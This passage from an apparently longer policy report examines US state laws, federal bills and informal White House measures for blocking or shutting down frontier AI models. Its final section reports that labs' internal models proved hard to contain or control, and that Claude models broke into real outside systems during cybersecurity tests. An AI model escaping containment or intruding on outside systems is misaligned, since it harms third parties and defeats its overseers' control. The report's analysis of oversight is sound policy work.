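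*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls the moratorium "a terrible idea" and a strategic blunder for the left. It argues that a pause meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably make it worse. For example, a freeze on construction could make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, and a few very large companies own most of them. The article calls instead for democratic control over how AI develops.

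Sanders could reply that his bill demands such control, because its moratorium is supposed to end only when the federal government starts approving AI products. That is a good answer to Brookings and Jacobin about his bill, but local moratoria contain no such condition. The bill's condition also applies only to products before their release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without anyone's approval. Preventing that would take a law about models, which Congress could pass without blocking any data centers.

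## Who can stop an AI model: state laws and federal proposals

As of December 2026, no federal or state law written for AI lets an American official block the release of a frontier model because it is dangerous, or order a running one shut down. The companies that build the models make both decisions. A president might try to use emergency powers, and a state attorney general might sue a company under a consumer law, but neither power was designed for this purpose. California can fine a company that breaks its own safety promises, and the White House has informal influence over who gets the newest models. Several bills in Congress would create a real veto.

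### California and New York

California came close to gaining the power to stop unsafe AI models in court in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to enforce these duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

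SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

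The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when it releases the model. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. It must send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not punish employees who report dangers.

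Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. If a company promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and then released one, the attorney general could sue. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it, and SB 53 doesn't provide for a court order to withdraw the model. California's general law against unlawful business practices does allow court orders, so an ambitious attorney general might try to use the two laws together. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

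In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the act in December 2025, and the final version follows SB 53 closely. From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish their frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state will have no power to refuse a release or shut a model down.

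The same thing has happened elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS's comparison of state bills with rules abroad, concludes that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Lobbying probably explains some of this, but legislators also had a fair reason to doubt that a state could evaluate a model, because no state employs many people qualified to do so.

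Disclosure can still help someone else stop a model. Employees, reporters and members of Congress can compare what a company does with what it promised. How much they learn will depend on how officials carry out SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

Local governments have less power over models than states do. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can refuse either company a building permit but can't regulate how it manages catastrophic risk from its models.

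### The effort to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without offering federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, but some Republican governors and senators still opposed the ban, and on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote overstates the opposition to preemption, because supporters of the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted to drop it once it was clearly going to fail.

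President Trump then tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome. A state with a law on that list could lose some of its money from a $42 billion broadband program. He also told the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

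All three methods are legally weak. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs. Agencies have limited power to add conditions to money that Congress has already granted. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, not AI models, and judges no longer have to defer to the FCC's reading of its own powers.

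The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026, but the main state laws on frontier models survived. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and SB 53 took effect on schedule. Illinois legislators passed a third such law, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The order may still have discouraged other states from acting, though that effect is hard to measure.

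In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States would keep general laws, such as those protecting children, and their zoning power over data centers. The White House also opposed creating a new federal agency to write AI rules. If Congress had passed this framework as written, the states would have lost their authority over frontier models without any federal regulator gaining it.

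Members of Congress then tried to trade preemption for federal safety rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, suggested that the draft could displace all three state laws for frontier developers.

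In July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the proposed preemption with the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and left general laws alone. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

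### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for a product that is the same in every state. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the July bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and a federal regulator could hire enough of them to be useful while fifty state offices could not. California also has more influence than its share of the country's voters would justify, because companies can't easily give up its market.

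State rules have rarely conflicted so far. A company that has 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The paperwork is a modest burden for a company with $500 million in revenue. Conflicts would matter much more if the states had vetoes. If each of 50 states independently had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, about 40% of safe models would be refused by at least one state.

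Opponents of preemption reply that the states are the only governments with binding rules for these companies. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition asked Congress to set a strong federal minimum and let states go beyond it.

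*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes this case most carefully. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. The preemption would expire after three years, so the states would regain their powers even if Congress did nothing. But three years is a long time in AI, and the states could not respond to a new danger in the meantime.

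Jurisdiction shopping is less of a problem for state AI laws than for data centers. A developer can't escape SB 53 by moving its headquarters to Texas if it still sells its model to Californians. A large state's rules are therefore harder to avoid, which is useful when they are good, but bad rules create problems for the whole country.

### Informal approval by the White House

The federal government has gained some control over releases without a new law. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict access to its GPT-5.6 model, according to a republished copy of the story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the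 government does not approve releases.

In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but kept the text private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and points out that the public does not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

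This may be the closest thing the country has to a way of refusing permission in advance, and it seems to have had some effect on OpenAI. But it depends on companies choosing to cooperate and on officials wanting to continue it. Unlike the British minister in the Iver case, the White House has not published its reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the testers look for the right dangers.

The secrecy also raises the question of regulatory capture. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that it favors large companies, which have read the framework, over open-source developers, whom the White House largely left out of the preview. Companies that have read the framework can prepare for the review, while smaller rivals have to guess what it requires. Outsiders can't tell whether the large companies wrote the rules in their own favor.

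In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies and the president's task force set deadlines for four goals of the "nonbinding accord", according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

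The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Auditors can report problems to a company's board, but the accord gives no one outside the company the power to act on those problems.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Each would set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

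| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Secretary of Commerce can block a release or order an emergency halt |

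The sponsors are all Democrats except Maloy, a Utah Republican. The FRONTIER Act lost its Republican sponsor when Trahan revised it, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte.

The MONITOR Act would make the regulator a full veto point, because a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. A slow review would delay the release. The other two bills would put more of the burden on officials to act against a model. A developer could keep a model running while officials gathered evidence, much as xAI kept its turbines running in Southaven.

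Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order based on a preliminary finding would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

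These limits protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but they also mean the model starts running again if officials do nothing. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent may be as hard as proving that Davis-Besse's nozzles were cracked before anyone had inspected them. The July bill also made this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could have stepped in on those grounds if the Commerce Secretary was reluctant to act.

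The penalty for defying an order would have been up to $10 million a day for each violation, roughly equal to one hour of SpaceX's planned capital spending. Willful violations would also have been crimes, and the threat of prosecution would probably have worried executives more than the fine.

The July bill would require the largest developers to hire a private verifier to judge continuously whether they had reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, so it could shop around for a lenient one. Suppose five verifiers would each independently pass a dangerous model 30% of the time, the rate used for reviewers earlier. If the developer could find out their views in advance, it would find at least one willing to pass the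 model 83% of the time.

The bill partly guarded against this by having the regulator license the verifiers and the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether they were independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by using government evaluators, who would be harder for a single company to influence but might all be slow to notice a danger their shared training had not covered.

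Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that now evaluates models, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

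The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until late 2028. At the invented growth rates used earlier, a company's effective computing power would grow eightfold in that time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, which is faster but leaves little time to hire people who understand the models. The same shortage would be a problem under the MONITOR Act, since a regulator without staff can't review applications.

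The SAFE AI Act has the widest support on paper because it has one Republican backer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" and Maloy stressed that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they released the outline in November. Like the data center bills, all three will probably lapse in early January.

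Companies are trying to influence the text. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Companies routinely propose legislation, and this is regulatory capture only if legislators adopt the text without testing it. But few people in Congress know as much about frontier models as the companies do.

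The European Union already has a power like the one these bills would create. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's decisions apply only in the EU, but a recall there would give American officials a reason to look at the same model.

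### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Federal officials have already used their power against an AI company, though they did so because the company wanted to limit how its models were used. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of military work.

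In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

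The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they leave companies unsure how far the government can go. If a company refuses some uses of its model and the government stops buying from it, the company can't know whether a judge will see an ordinary purchasing decision or punishment for criticism.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument has some force in war, when a commander doesn't want a supplier to be able to change or disable a system mid-operation. But a developer needs some of the same control to withdraw a dangerous model. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most advanced developers of AI models to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep.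 Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). If both ideas became policy, a company might have to keep a control that led the Pentagon to consider it a security risk.

The case suggests a risk in having a single regulator approve models. A regulator that can refuse a model for being too dangerous might also refuse one for being too restricted, especially if the president can direct the regulator and the military wants the product, as it wants xAI's Grok. State laws can't prevent this pressure, because states have no say in what the Pentagon buys. Courts can stop it, but only after the government has acted, and Anthropic's experience shows that they don't do so reliably.

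A federal safety law might still improve matters. The Pentagon used purchasing powers it would have with or without a new regulator. A law with published standards and a right to appeal would at least make it easier to tell a safety decision from a political one. The law would also have to limit the regulator's reasons for refusing a model, and no sponsor has made that a selling point.

### Models that stay inside the company

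A veto on release does not stop a company from using a model internally. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests have shown that these stronger models are hard to contain or control. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

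Companies can use an unreleased model for valuable work, such as writing software or helping to design its successor. If a regulator could block only releases, a company that expected a refusal could use the model privately and avoid review. A strict release veto might make the most dangerous models less visible without stopping companies from using them.

Models can also do damage during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A release review would have come too late to prevent those break-ins, though it might have delayed the release of a model that had caused one.

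Existing laws and the federal proposals treat companies' internal use of their models differently. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the state can't order them to stop that use. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend internal use in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test models before companies deploy them internally and before they release them. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, so a company could use a model for its own work long before getting a license.

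A rule on internal use is harder to enforce than one on release, because releases are public. The regulator would need to know what each company is training and running, which depends on access to its systems and on employees who feel safe reporting what they see. Government evaluators inside the companies could help, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. But inspectors missed the warning signs at the Davis-Besse plant, and the warning signs in a frontier model are far less familiar.
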